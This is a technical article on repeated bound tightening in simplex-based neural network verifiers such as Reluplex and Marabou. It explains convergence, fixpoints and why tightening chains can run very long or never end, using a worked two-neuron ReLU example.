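# Repeated bound tightening in simplex-based neural network verifiers: convergence, stopping rules and scheduling

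## How a neural network query becomes equations, bounds and case splits

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. Testing runs the network on a finite number of inputs, whereas a verifier determines whether any input in a whole region, usually an infinite one, leads to an output that the user wants to exclude. One family of verifiers relies on the simplex method, an algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. As they search, these verifiers keep a lower and an upper bound on the value of every neuron and use the network's equations to tighten them. Tighter bounds reduce the amount of searching, but each improvement can make another possible. This chain of improvements may be very long or endless, so the verifier has to stop tightening at some point.

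The best-known members of the family are Reluplex and its successor Marabou. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method to deal directly with ReLUs, the simple non-linear functions found in most networks of the time. The paper applies the method to 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier methods could manage. Marabou followed in 2019, rewritten from scratch with its own simplex engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which supports more than ten kinds of non-linear function and came second in the field's 2023 annual competition.

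Simplex-based tools no longer lead that competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools. Marabou was not one of them, and first place went to α,β-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds through the network on graphics processors. Marabou remains in use as a research platform, particularly for verifiers that must produce a checkable proof of their result.

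### From network to query

The general question, as stated in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), is whether a network N has an input x that satisfies an input property φ while the output N(x) violates an output property ψ. For an image classifier, φ may allow every pixel to change by at most some small ε, and a violation of ψ means that another class scores at least as high as the original one. In one ACAS Xu query, the solver looked for an input that describes a distant and much slower intruder aircraft and raises the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" above 1500.

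If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable and the input is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds on the whole region. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even when the property has only linear constraints on inputs and outputs. Every known method can therefore take exponential time in the worst case.

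To turn a network into a query, the verifier represents each hidden neuron with two variables, b and f. The variable b is the weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, and f is the result of applying the ReLU function, ReLU(b) = max(0, b). Each weighted sum becomes a linear equation. The input region and the forbidden outputs become bounds. Each variable x has a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x), either of which may be infinite. The pairs f = ReLU(b) are the only part of the query that is not linear. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write the query as a tuple ⟨x, A, l, u, R⟩ in *PICID*, a proof-producing verifier built on Marabou. A solution is a vector x that satisfies the linear equations A·x = 0, the bounds l ≤ x ≤ u and every ReLU pair in the set R.

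A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show all of this. Its inputs x1 and x2 both lie in [0, 1], and its hidden neurons compute

- b1 = x1 − x2, with f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = x1 − 2·x2, with f2 = ReLU(b2)

The smallest value of b1 occurs at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and the largest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The same two corners give the extremes of b2, and the ReLU sets any negative value to 0.

| Variable | Lower bound | Upper bound |
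|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| b1 | −1 | 1 |
| b2 | −2 | 1 |
| f1 | 0 | 1 |
| f2 | 0 | 1 |

A ReLU with input b and output f has two linear phases. In the active phase, b ≥ 0 and f = b. In the inactive phase, b ≤ 0 and f = 0. The initial ranges of b1 and b2 both include negative and positive values, so the bounds alone do not determine which phase either neuron is in.

A complete query also needs an output and a property. Let the output be y = f2 − f1, and let the forbidden outputs be those with y ≥ 0.5. This adds a row for y and the bound l(y) = 0.5. We can show by hand that the query is unsatisfiable. Since b2 = b1 − x2, b2 is never larger than b1, so f2 is never larger than f1 and y is never above zero. A solver has to reach the same conclusion from the rows and bounds.

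### Tableau, assignment and pivot

The simplex method arranges the equations in a tableau. Each row gives one variable, a basic variable, as a weighted sum of the non-basic variables. In the example b1, b2 and y start as basic, while x1, x2, f1 and f2 are non-basic:

```
b1 = x1 − x2
b2 = x1 − 2·x2
y  = f2 − f1
```

Alongside the tableau the solver holds an assignment, a current value for every variable. The assignment always satisfies the rows, but it may lie outside some of the bounds, and the method works by removing such violations. It can change a non-basic variable directly, after which the basic variables follow from the rows. It cannot do this with a basic variable. If a basic variable is too small or too large, the solver first exchanges it with a non-basic variable from its row that still has room to move in the right direction. This exchange is a pivot. Pivoting b2 with x1, for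 instance, turns the first two rows into

```
x1 = b2 + 2·x2
b1 = b2 + x2
```

The pivot doesn't change the solutions, because it only scales rows and adds them to one another, but individual rows now relate different variables. No row of the original tableau relates b1 to b2, while the new tableau contains b1 = b2 + x2. Since x2 is never negative, any lower bound on b2 is also a lower bound on b1. Pivots therefore give the solver new equations for deriving bounds.

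If a basic variable violates a bound and no other variable in its row can be changed to correct the violation without breaking its own bounds, the linear part of the query has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that, in every such case, some variable has a derived lower bound that exceeds its upper bound.

### The search loop

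Reluplex adds the ReLU pairs to this scheme and temporarily allows violations of them too. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes one schedule. The solver runs simplex until all variables are within their bounds. It then finds a pair with f ≠ ReLU(b) and repairs it by changing either f or b, pivoting first if that variable is basic. The repair may push another variable out of bounds, so simplex runs again. If every bound and every pair holds at some point, the assignment is a counterexample.

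Katz and colleagues work through a small satisfiable query that this loop solves by repairs alone. The two-neuron query goes differently. Starting from zero everywhere, one possible run looks like this:

| Repair | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Still violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| raise y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | second ReLU |
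| raise b2 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | first ReLU |
| raise f1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | second ReLU |
| raise b2 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | first ReLU |
| raise f1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | f2 is above 1 |

The solver must lower f1 to 0.5 to bring f2 back to 1, because y is already at its lower bound. This restores the assignment on the previous line, so the solver can cycle forever.

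To avoid repairing the same ReLUs forever, the solver uses case splits. It counts the repairs to each ReLU, and when one ReLU's count reaches a threshold (Katz and colleagues found 5 to work well), it assumes a phase for that ReLU. It sets l(b) = 0 for the active phase or u(b) = 0 for the inactive one, continues the search, and tries the other phase later. If the underlying version of simplex always terminates, the threshold guarantees that the whole procedure does too.

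Splits give the search the shape of a tree. Each node is a search state, given by the splits made on the way to it. When a contradiction appears, the solver backtracks: it returns to an earlier search state, restores the bounds that held there, and takes the phase it has not yet tried. The query is unsatisfiable if every branch ends in a contradiction. In the example a search that relies on splits alone may have to visit all four combinations of phases:

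- Both active: y = b2 − b1 = −x2, which is at most 0.
- First active, second inactive: y = −f1, at most 0.
- First inactive, second active: y = b2 = b1 − x2, at most 0 because b1 ≤ 0.
- Both inactive: y = 0.

Each of these contradicts y ≥ 0.5. Four cases are easy to check, but n ReLUs give 2ⁿ cases, and one ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

Marabou still uses a search tree, but since version 2.0 it runs a procedure called DeepSoI at each search state by default. DeepSoI minimises the sum of all the pairs' violations instead of repairing the pairs one by one. The encoding has also changed. For every ReLU, the solver now introduces an auxiliary variable a = f − b with lower bound 0, so that u(a) = 0 forces f = b. In the example, a1 starts in [0, 2] and a2 in [0, 3]. A split into the active phase sets l(b) and u(a) to 0, and a split into the inactive phase sets u(b) and u(f) to 0. Neither split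 adds an equation to the tableau, so one search state differs from the next only in its bounds.

Verifiers well outside the simplex family also follow this pattern. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) classifies Reluplex as a special case of branch and bound, which divides a problem and discards the parts that provably contain no solution. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes most modern verifiers as combining case splitting with bound propagation.

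### What a tighter bound saves

A split is necessary only while both phases are possible. If the solver derives a strictly positive lower bound on b or f, the ReLU is active in every remaining solution. If it derives a strictly negative upper bound on b, the ReLU is inactive. Either way, the relation between b and f becomes a linear equation, and the solver doesn't have to split on that ReLU in that part of the tree. These savings multiply, because each split avoided near the root would have doubled the tree beneath it.

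Bound tightening alone can show that the two-neuron query is unsatisfiable, with no pivots or case splits. Since y = f2 − f1, y ≥ 0.5 and f1 ≥ 0, f2 must be at least 0.5. The second neuron is therefore active, and b2 ≥ 0.5 as well. Since b2 = x1 − 2·x2 and x1 is at most 1, x2 is at most 0.25, and since x2 is at least 0, x1 is at least 0.5. Then b1 = x1 − x2 is at least 0.25, so the first neuron is active too. The solver can now repeat these steps with the tighter bounds. From f1 ≥ 0.25 it gets f2 ≥ 0.75, which gives x1 ≥ 0.75 and x2 ≤ 0.125, then b1 ≥ 0.625, and finally f2 ≥ 1.125. But f2 is at most 1, so the query is unsatisfiable.

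The effect is weaker in real networks, but still visible. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds eliminated all the others. For each query, the maximum split depth, averaged over the networks tested, was between 21 and 69, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network. These results come from one family of networks and include no comparison run without bound tightening, so they do not measure how much of the reduction is due to the bounds. A side experiment on eight simple satisfiable queries is also consistent with the effect. The commercial optimiser Gurobi quickly solved the three queries it could solve without case splits but reached the four-hour limit on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

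Tightening itself takes computation, because each derivation goes through a row and the bounds on its variables, and a large network has many rows. General-purpose simplex solvers therefore use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues judged that it is worth the computation in verification because it eliminates ReLUs, and they left the amount of tightening to a heuristic.

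## What one round of tightening does and what saturation means

The solver derives new bounds from the tableau rows and the ReLU pairs. It processes one constraint at a time, using only the current bounds on the variables in that constraint.

### Tightening from a row

Take the row x = y + z. If y and z are both at least 1, then x is at least 2, even if the solver has so far only known that x ≥ 0. With a negative coefficient the opposite bound counts: in x = y − z, the smallest x combines the smallest y with the largest z. Katz and colleagues state this as two rules, deriveLowerBound and deriveUpperBound. For a basic variable xi with the row xi = Σ cj·xj, the rules compute

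```
new l(xi) = Σ cj·l(xj) over all cj > 0  +  Σ cj·u(xj) over all cj < 0
new u(xi) = Σ cj·u(xj) over all cj > 0  +  Σ cj·l(xj) over all cj < 0
```

The solver accepts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one. Neither formula uses the current assignment, so the solver can apply the rules at any point in the search, even while some variables are out of bounds.

In this form the rules tighten only the basic variable, but a row is an equation that we can solve for any of its variables. The row x = y + z is also y = x − z, so x ≤ 5 and z ≥ 1 give y ≤ 4. Solving a row this way leaves the other rows unchanged, so it is not a pivot. *On feasibility based bounds tightening* (Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues, 2012), which studies the same procedure for general optimisation problems, gives an example of the extra tightening this allows. Let p + q + r = 0, with all three variables in [0, 1].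 If p is basic, the row reads p = −q − r, and Reluplex's two rules fix p at 0 but leave q and r in [0, 1]. Solving the same row for q and for r fixes them at 0 as well.

The resulting bounds are the best a single row can give, because for each bound, some choice of values within the bounds satisfies the row and reaches it. Applying the row again therefore changes nothing until another constraint changes the bound of a variable they share, which is the only reason tightening has to be repeated.

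### Tightening through a ReLU

For a pair f = ReLU(b), Isac and colleagues use five rules in their work on proof production:

| Direction | Known bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| input to output | l(b) > 0 | l(f) = l(b) |
| input to output | u(b) > 0 | u(f) = u(b) |
| input to output | u(b) ≤ 0 | u(f) = 0 |
| output to input | l(f) > 0 | l(b) = l(f) |
| output to input | any u(f) | u(b) = u(f) |

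The rules from output to input let a property of the network's output restrict its inputs. In the two-neuron query, y ≥ 0.5 forces f2 ≥ 0.5, and the fourth rule turns this into b2 ≥ 0.5. A lower bound of 0 on f has no effect on b, because f = 0 is compatible with every negative b.

Marabou's current encoding also has the auxiliary variable a = f − b. It equals max(0, −b), so it is a mirror image of f that is positive only where the neuron is inactive. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) lists the eight rules that Marabou uses with this encoding. Five of them involve a, and since one of the five is a special case of another, they come down to four:

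- If l(b) ≤ 0, then u(a) = −l(b).
- For any u(a), l(b) = −u(a).
- If l(f) > 0, then u(a) = 0.
- If l(a) > 0, then u(f) = 0.

In the two-neuron network, a1 and a2 started with upper bounds of 2 and 3. Since b1 ≥ −1 and b2 ≥ −2, the first of these rules lowers those bounds to 1 and 2. The list has no rule that derives l(b) directly from l(f), but a positive l(f) sets u(a) to 0, and solving the row f = b + a for b then gives b ≥ l(f).

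Bound tightening needs the ReLU rules as well as the rows. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) has an example network in which the second neuron's input is b2 = −2·f1. Since f1 is never negative, the row gives u(b2) = 0. The ReLU rule then gives u(f2) = 0, so the second neuron is inactive and the solver never has to split on it. No linear equation in that network gives this bound on f2, because it depends on the shape of the ReLU function. Proof-producing verifiers therefore record such a step as a separate lemma, with the bound that caused it and the rule that justifies it.

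### A round as an operator on the bounds

Let B be the list of all bounds the solver currently holds, two for each variable. A round is one pass over all the constraints under consideration. *An Algorithm-Independent Measure of Progress for Linear Constraint Propagation* (Sofranac, Gleixner and Pokutta, 2021) presents the same definition for mixed-integer programming, the branch of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. A round takes B and returns a new list T(B), so we can treat it as a function T and study its general properties.

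A list of bounds B′ is at least as tight as B if no lower bound in B′ is smaller than the corresponding one in B and no upper bound is larger. T(B) is always at least as tight as B because the solver accepts only improvements.

T is also monotone: if B′ is at least as tight as B, then T(B′) is at least as tight as T(B). A round consists only of steps that preserve this order. The formula for a new lower bound multiplies positive coefficients by lower bounds and negative coefficients by upper bounds, so raising a lower bound or reducing an upper bound never lowers the sum. Likewise, these changes never raise a new upper bound. In the ReLU rules, a tighter known bound gives a new bound that is at least as tight, and it may allow a rule to apply that did not apply before. Keeping the better of the old and the new bound also preserves the order, and so does applying many such steps in succession.

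The third property is that T never excludes a solution. Suppose a solution of the query lies within B. It satisfies every row exactly and lies between the current bounds, so its value for xi must lie between the new l(xi) and u(xi). It also satisfies every ReLU pair, and the ReLU rules hold for all such pairs, so the bounds they produce don't exclude it either. The solution therefore lies within the bounds after one step and, by induction, after any number of steps.

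The bounds are therefore valid whenever the solver stops, even in the middle of a round. If they have determined a neuron's phase, no later round can change it. If l(x) has risen above u(x) for some variable, there is no solution. Stopping early can only leave bounds wider than they might have been. After a case split, all this holds for the solutions that agree with the split.

The argument assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so rounding may make a lower bound slightly too high. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this. In *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, Miné uses this scheme to analyse embedded software. Reluplex uses a weaker safeguard, measuring the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilding the tableau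 from the original one if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the result but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

Isac and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters. They had Marabou produce proofs for 113 unsatisfiable ACAS Xu queries, and a separate program checked the contradiction at each finished branch of the search trees. It checked more than 1.46 million contradictions and rejected the proofs for 77 branches. The solver cvc5 then showed that all 77 branches did contain a contradiction, so the verdicts were right despite the faulty proofs. These runs cover one family of networks, with several of Marabou's tightening methods switched off.

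### One fixpoint, many paths

A list of bounds that a further round leaves unchanged is a fixpoint of T. There are usually many fixpoints, since any single solution of the query is one when written as bounds with l(x) = u(x) for every variable. "The fixpoint" means the widest one inside the starting bounds. Belotti and colleagues call it the greatest fixed point, while computer scientists who order bounds by the information they carry call it the least fixed point.

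Because the tightening rules are monotone, the order in which the solver applies them can't change the fixpoint it reaches. Let C be any fixpoint inside the starting bounds. When the solver applies a rule to bounds that contain C, the new bounds must contain the result of applying that rule to C, which is C itself. The solver's bounds therefore always contain C, whatever order it uses. If two orders both reach a fixpoint, each result must contain the other, so they are equal. *The Rough Guide to Constraint Propagation* states this as a short lemma about monotone functions in general.

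The lemma covers only runs that terminate, and some sequences of improvements never do. For these, Apt proves in *The Essence of Constraint Propagation* that every fair order, meaning one that processes every constraint infinitely often, leads to the same limit. The proof compares an arbitrary fair order with rounds that process all constraints simultaneously. The fair order eventually achieves at least as much as any given number of simultaneous rounds, because it keeps returning to every constraint. Conversely, m single steps never achieve more than m simultaneous rounds.

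Convergence can fail without fairness. In one of Apt's examples, two functions take turns raising a number by 1, and a third sets it directly to the limit. A schedule that only alternates between the first two runs forever without reaching the limit. A solver could also run forever if it kept returning to two rows that tighten each other's bounds and never processed a third row that would bring the bounds to their limit.

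The path to the fixpoint does depend on the order. It also depends on when a new bound takes effect. Sofranac and colleagues contrast programs that use an improvement immediately with parallel ones that apply all improvements at the end of the round. The two-neuron query shows how large the difference can be. Start from the bounds given earlier together with y ≥ 0.5, leave out the auxiliary variables, and solve each row for all its variables:

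| Order within a round | Contradiction in round | Conflicting bounds |
|---|---|---|
| y, second ReLU, b2, b1, first ReLU | 2 | b1 ≥ 0.625 and b1 ≤ 0.5 |
| the same in reverse | 5 | b1 ≥ 0.375 and b1 ≤ 0.25 |
| all at once, new bounds used from the next round | 7 | f1 ≥ 0.375 and f1 ≤ 0.25 |

All three find that the query has no solution. The first is fastest because it follows the path information takes here, from the output back to the inputs and then forward to the first neuron. The upper bounds in the table come from solving the row y = f2 − f1 for f1, which gives f1 ≤ 0.5 in the first round. The earlier derivation by hand needed a few more steps because it did not use that bound.

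Saturation means that no rule improves any bound. In exact arithmetic, the solver has then reached the fixpoint. A solver with an improvement threshold treats the bounds as saturated once no rule improves any of them by more than the threshold, so they may still be some distance from the fixpoint.

### The fixpoint, the linear bounds and the true range

Even at the fixpoint, a neuron's bounds are usually wider than its true range, which runs from the smallest to the largest value it takes over the whole input region. The fixpoint bounds are easy to confuse with this range, and also with the tightest bounds that all the linear constraints imply together.

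All three differ for the output y = f2 − f1 of the two-neuron network if we drop the property y ≥ 0.5. We describe each ReLU as closely as linear inequalities allow, using f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, and an upper limit given by the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The upper limits are f1 ≤ (b1 + 1)/2 and f2 ≤ (b2 + 2)/3.

| Range of y | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| fixpoint of the rounds | −1 | 1 |
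| tightest linear bounds | −0.75 | 0.67 |
| true range | −0.5 | 0 |

The rounds stop at [−1, 1] because f1 and f2 each lie in [0, 1] and the row for y combines their extremes. The bounds don't record that f2 cannot be 1 while f1 is 0. The added inequalities don't tighten the bounds either, since each one alone still allows both f1 and f2 to reach 0 and 1.

Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, does better because it uses all the constraints together. It still allows y = 0.67 at x1 = x2 = 0, where b2 is 0 and the real neuron outputs 0, because the straight line permits any f2 up to 2/3. Without this slack, the true range has its lower end at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, where f1 = 0.5 and f2 = 0.

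Computing time differs just as much. Finding the true ranges is in general as hard as solving the original problem. Finding the tightest linear bounds requires two linear programs per variable, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. According to Belotti and colleagues, optimisation solvers usually run these programs only at the root of the search tree or on rare occasions, whereas they run the much faster rounds of tightening at every node.

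For the same set of linear constraints, the bounds from linear programming always lie within the fixpoint bounds. But rounds that also apply the ReLU rules can find contradictions that linear programming misses. In the two-neuron query with y ≥ 0.5, the linear constraints above still have a solution because they allow y up to 0.67. The rounds find the contradiction because the ReLU rules establish that the second neuron is active and replace its looser constraints with f2 = b2. A linear program could also use this fact, but only after its constraints are rebuilt from the tighter bounds.

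### Saturation depends on the current basis

The fixpoint depends on the current rows, and a pivot changes them. For example, the equations x − y = 0 and x + y = 0, with both variables in [−1, 1], have only the solution x = y = 0. But the first equation gives x = y and the second gives x = −y, so under either one, a range of [−1, 1] for one variable gives the same range for the other. No rule can tighten a bound, so the bounds are saturated from the start.

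In the tableau, each equation has its own basic variable, with both bounds set to 0. Katz and colleagues encode equations this way. Calling these variables s and t, we have the rows on the left, and pivoting s with x gives the rows on the right:

```
s = x − y          x = s + y
t = x + y          t = s + 2·y
```

Solving the new second row for y gives y = (t − s)/2. Since s and t are both 0, y is 0, and the first row then gives x = 0. The pivot shrinks the fixpoint from the whole square to a single point because the new row combines two equations that tightening had previously used only one at a time.

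The same thing happens in the two-neuron network. Suppose the solver has derived b2 ≥ 0.5 and uses only the rows for b1 and b2. As in the hand derivation, it obtains b1 ≥ 0.25, and further rounds over these two rows do not improve the bounds. The pivot of b2 with x1 described earlier produces the row b1 = b2 + x2, which gives b1 ≥ 0.5 in one step. This is the best possible bound, because b1 equals 0.5 at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.

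If the simplex method maximises a basic variable xi under the linear constraints, it ends with a row in which every non-basic variable is at the bound that keeps xi from rising further. Tightening xi's upper bound with that row gives exactly this maximum. So for each upper or lower bound on a variable, some basis gives the tightest value that the linear constraints imply, though different variables generally need different bases.

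Row tightening can't go beyond that limit. Isac and colleagues proved that any bound derived through a series of row tightenings can also be derived from the starting bounds using a single linear combination of the original rows. In their example, b1 = x1 − x2, with x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1, so b1 ≥ 1. The neuron is active, so f1 = b1 and therefore f1 ≥ 1. Adding the two equations gives f1 = x1 − x2, which yields f1 ≥ 1 directly from the bounds on x1 and x2. Only the ReLU rules add information not already in the rows and the starting bounds.

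Saturation therefore applies only to the current tableau, and the next pivot may allow further tightening. Every bound derived before the pivot remains valid after it, because the old and new rows have the same solutions.

### From infinite to finite bounds

Many bounds are infinite at the start. In the encoding of Katz and colleagues, the query bounds only the inputs and outputs. The hidden variables are unbounded, except that every f has the lower bound 0. Tightening first has to give the other hidden variables finite bounds, and this process works differently from the later improvements.

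A row gives xi a finite lower bound exactly when every bound that enters the formula is finite, whatever its size. Sofranac and colleagues conclude from this that, for linear constraints, if one round makes no infinite bound finite, no later round will either, because the next round starts with the same pattern of finite and infinite bounds. All such changes therefore happen in consecutive rounds at the start, and there are at most as many of these rounds as there are initially infinite bounds.

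In a feed-forward network with bounded inputs, one round is enough if it processes the layers in order. The input bounds give finite bounds for every b in the first hidden layer, the ReLU rules then give bounds for f, and the next layer can use those immediately. If new bounds take effect only in the following round, the process takes two rounds per hidden layer, one for the weighted sums and one for the ReLUs.

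The conclusion about an unbroken run does not hold for the ReLU rules, because some of them depend on the size of a bound. Suppose that b has no finite lower bound and l(f) is 0. The solver may spend several rounds improving only finite bounds before one of these improvements raises l(f) to 0.1, which makes l(b) jump from −∞ to 0.1. Each infinite bound can become finite only once, because the solver never loosens a bound, so a query with n variables allows at most 2n such changes. Improvements to finite bounds have no comparable limit, because each can be followed by a smaller one.

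## Why tightening can go on for very long or for ever

In the two-neuron network, two case splits are enough to make the rounds of tightening go on for ever. This happens without the property y ≥ 0.5, in the branch where the first neuron is inactive and the second is active. The first split sets u(b1) = 0, and since b1 = x1 − x2, this gives x1 ≤ x2. The second sets l(b2) = 0, and since b2 = x1 − 2·x2, this gives x2 ≤ x1/2. Together they give x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1/2. Neither input can be negative, so the only solution is x1 = x2 = 0.

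### Bounds that halve in every round

Row tightening approaches this solution without reaching it. Suppose that each round processes the row for b2 first, which gives u(x2) = u(x1)/2, and then the row for b1, which lowers u(x1) to u(x2):

| Round | u(x2) | u(x1) |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 |
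| k | 2⁻ᵏ | 2⁻ᵏ |

Half of a positive number is positive, so in exact arithmetic no round brings either upper bound to 0. The lower bounds on the inputs stay at 0 throughout. If new bounds take effect only in the following round, each halving takes two rounds, because an improvement passes through only one row per round.

Neither split has this effect alone. If only the first neuron is fixed as inactive, the solver derives that u(x1) is at most u(x2), which tightens nothing because both are already 1. If only the second is fixed as active, the first round lowers u(x2) to 0.5, and after that no row improves the bounds on the inputs.

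The endless rounds are also unnecessary here, because the search starts with every variable at zero, and this assignment already satisfies the rows, the bounds and both ReLU pairs of the branch. A solver that waited for saturation before checking its assignment would never return this solution.

### The number of rounds

The speed of the chain depends on the weights. Replace the 2 in the second neuron by a number r > 1, so that b2 = x1 − r·x2. The row for b2 now gives u(x2) = u(x1)/r, and after k rounds both upper bounds equal r⁻ᵏ. They are down to a width ε once

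```
k ≥ ln(1/ε) / ln(r)
```

For ε = 10⁻⁶ this takes 20 rounds with r = 2 and 1,389 rounds with r = 1.01. Reducing ε adds relatively few rounds; with r = 1.01, each further decimal digit takes about 231 more. Moving r closer to 1 has a much larger effect. For small r − 1, ln(r) is roughly r − 1, so halving the distance between r and 1 roughly doubles the number of rounds. If r = 1 + 2⁻ᵖ, writing r down takes about p binary digits, but the number of rounds grows like 2ᵖ, so the running time can be exponential in the length of the input.

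Belotti and colleagues use a similar example with two equations, a·x1 = x2 and x1 = a·x2, where a > 1 and both variables lie in [0, 1]. Both rows tighten the bounds, so each round divides them by a². They conclude that, for any accuracy, no fixed number of rounds is enough to reach it on every instance.

In a network, r close to 1 means that two neurons respond to almost the same combination of inputs. Such near-coincidences can also arise by accident. In their short note *On the convergence of feasibility based bounds tightening*, Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues (2010) call these cases "far from rare", especially when earlier floating-point calculations have left a slight difference between two coefficients that should be equal. They give no count to support this.

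### Steps of constant size

With r = 1, both neurons compute x1 − x2. We add a property y ≥ δ for some small positive δ. The first neuron is inactive, so f1 = 0, and the property gives b2 ≥ δ. The two rows then give x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≥ x2 + δ, which cannot both hold.

Tightening takes many rounds to show this. Each round lowers both upper bounds by δ and raises both lower bounds by δ, so after k rounds each input lies in [kδ, 1 − kδ]. The two ends meet after 1/(2δ) rounds. With δ = 10⁻⁶, both inputs are fixed at 0.5 after 500,000 rounds, and the next round gives the contradiction. Unlike the halving chain, this process ends, and the contradiction lets the solver close the branch. But every step has the same size δ, so the solver cannot tell from the step size that a contradiction is coming.

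This pattern has long been known in constraint programming, which searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. Bordeaux, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) give the example of x < y and y < x in *The Complexity of Integer Bound Propagation*, where both variables are whole numbers between 0 and 10⁸. Each iteration shrinks the bounds by one, so by their count it takes 10⁸ iterations to find that no possible values remain, even though each bound can be written in 27 binary digits. They report that this happens repeatedly in problems with large numerical ranges and limits the use of constraint programming in software verification.

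The halving chain and the constant steps belong to one family. Keep the property y ≥ δ and let r be 1 or more, so that x1 ≥ r·x2 + δ. In each round the upper bounds change from u to (u − δ)/r, while the lower bounds change from l to r·l + δ. For r > 1, solving these two recurrences shows that the bounds first contradict each other in the round k where

```
r²ᵏ > 1 + (r − 1)/δ
```

As r approaches 1, this condition turns into k > 1/(2δ), the result for constant steps. The table compares the branch with and without the property, for ε = δ = 10⁻⁶:

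| r | No property: rounds until the width is at most ε | Property y ≥ δ: rounds until contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 145 | 61 |
| 1.01 | 1,389 | 463 |
| 1.001 | 13,823 | 3,457 |
| 1 | no improvement at all | 500,001 |

With the property, the chains are finite because the lower bounds rise to meet the falling upper bounds. For r = 2, the lower bounds rise by only 10⁻⁶ in the first step, but each later step is twice as large as the previous one.

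The last row also shows that the fixpoint can jump when a weight changes slightly. For r = 1 without the property, every pair with x1 = x2 is a solution, so the bounds stay at [0, 1], but for any r above 1 the fixpoint is the single point 0.

### How a bound feeds back into itself

All these chains contain a loop. In the halving chain, the row for b2 gives a new u(x2) from u(x1), and the row for b1 gives a new u(x1) from u(x2). Any improvement of u(x1) therefore leads to a further improvement of u(x1).

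Without such a loop, every chain must end, because we can order the bounds so that each depends only on earlier ones. The first bounds never change, and each later bound settles once the bounds it depends on have settled and the solver has processed its rules.

In a simple loop, one trip changes a bound from v to g·v + c. The factor g, the gain of the loop, is the product of the coefficients along the way, and c collects the contributions of bounds outside the loop. If the trip improves the bound at all, the gain determines what follows:

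- With g < 1, the bound approaches c/(1 − g), and its distance from that limit shrinks by the factor g on each trip.
- With g = 1, the bound moves by the same amount c on each trip.
- With g > 1, each step is g times as large as the previous one, until the bound contradicts another.

The upper bounds in the halving chain have a gain of 1/2. The original query with y ≥ 0.5 also has a loop, but its gain is greater than 1. In the derivation by hand, each trip around the loop multiplied the lower bound on f2 by 1.5, from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1.125, which is why the contradiction appeared so quickly.

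Forward propagation through a feed-forward network has no loops, because each layer's bounds depend only on those of earlier layers. One pass in layer order therefore finds every bound that forward propagation can find. Loops arise because verifiers also propagate bounds backward, by solving rows for their inputs, as in the halving chain, and by applying the ReLU rules from output to input. A constraint on the output, such as y ≥ 0.5, gives backward propagation a starting point.

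*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) deliberately uses such a loop to verify Decima, a neural network that decides which computing job to run next. A forward pass derives ranges for all neurons from the input region, ignoring the property. A backward pass then starts from the forbidden outputs and tightens each neuron's range with two linear programs. In a small worked example, the forward pass places one neuron between −0.1 and 1, while the backward pass requires it to be at most −1.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the property holds without any case split. If the first backward pass doesn't prove the property, its tighter ranges go into another forward pass, and the two alternate until they prove the property or meet a stopping condition. Marabou 2.0 offers this analysis as one of its seven network-level methods for tightening bounds.

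Pivots also create loops, because they mix variables from different layers in one row. They are especially important in Reluplex, whose two rules tighten only the basic variable of a row. A basic variable appears in no other row, so the rows of a single tableau cannot form a loop on their own. A new bound can affect the row it came from only through a ReLU pair or after a pivot changes which variables are basic.

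A loop doesn't always produce a long chain. Bordeaux and colleagues give the constraints x + y = 7 and x + 1 ≥ 2y, with x in [0, 5] and y in [0, 10]. Both constraints contain both variables, so tightening the bounds on one can tighten those on the other, and then the first again. But tightening stops after five improvements, with x in [4, 5] and y in [2, 3]. The branches with only one split behave the same way, since their rows share both inputs.

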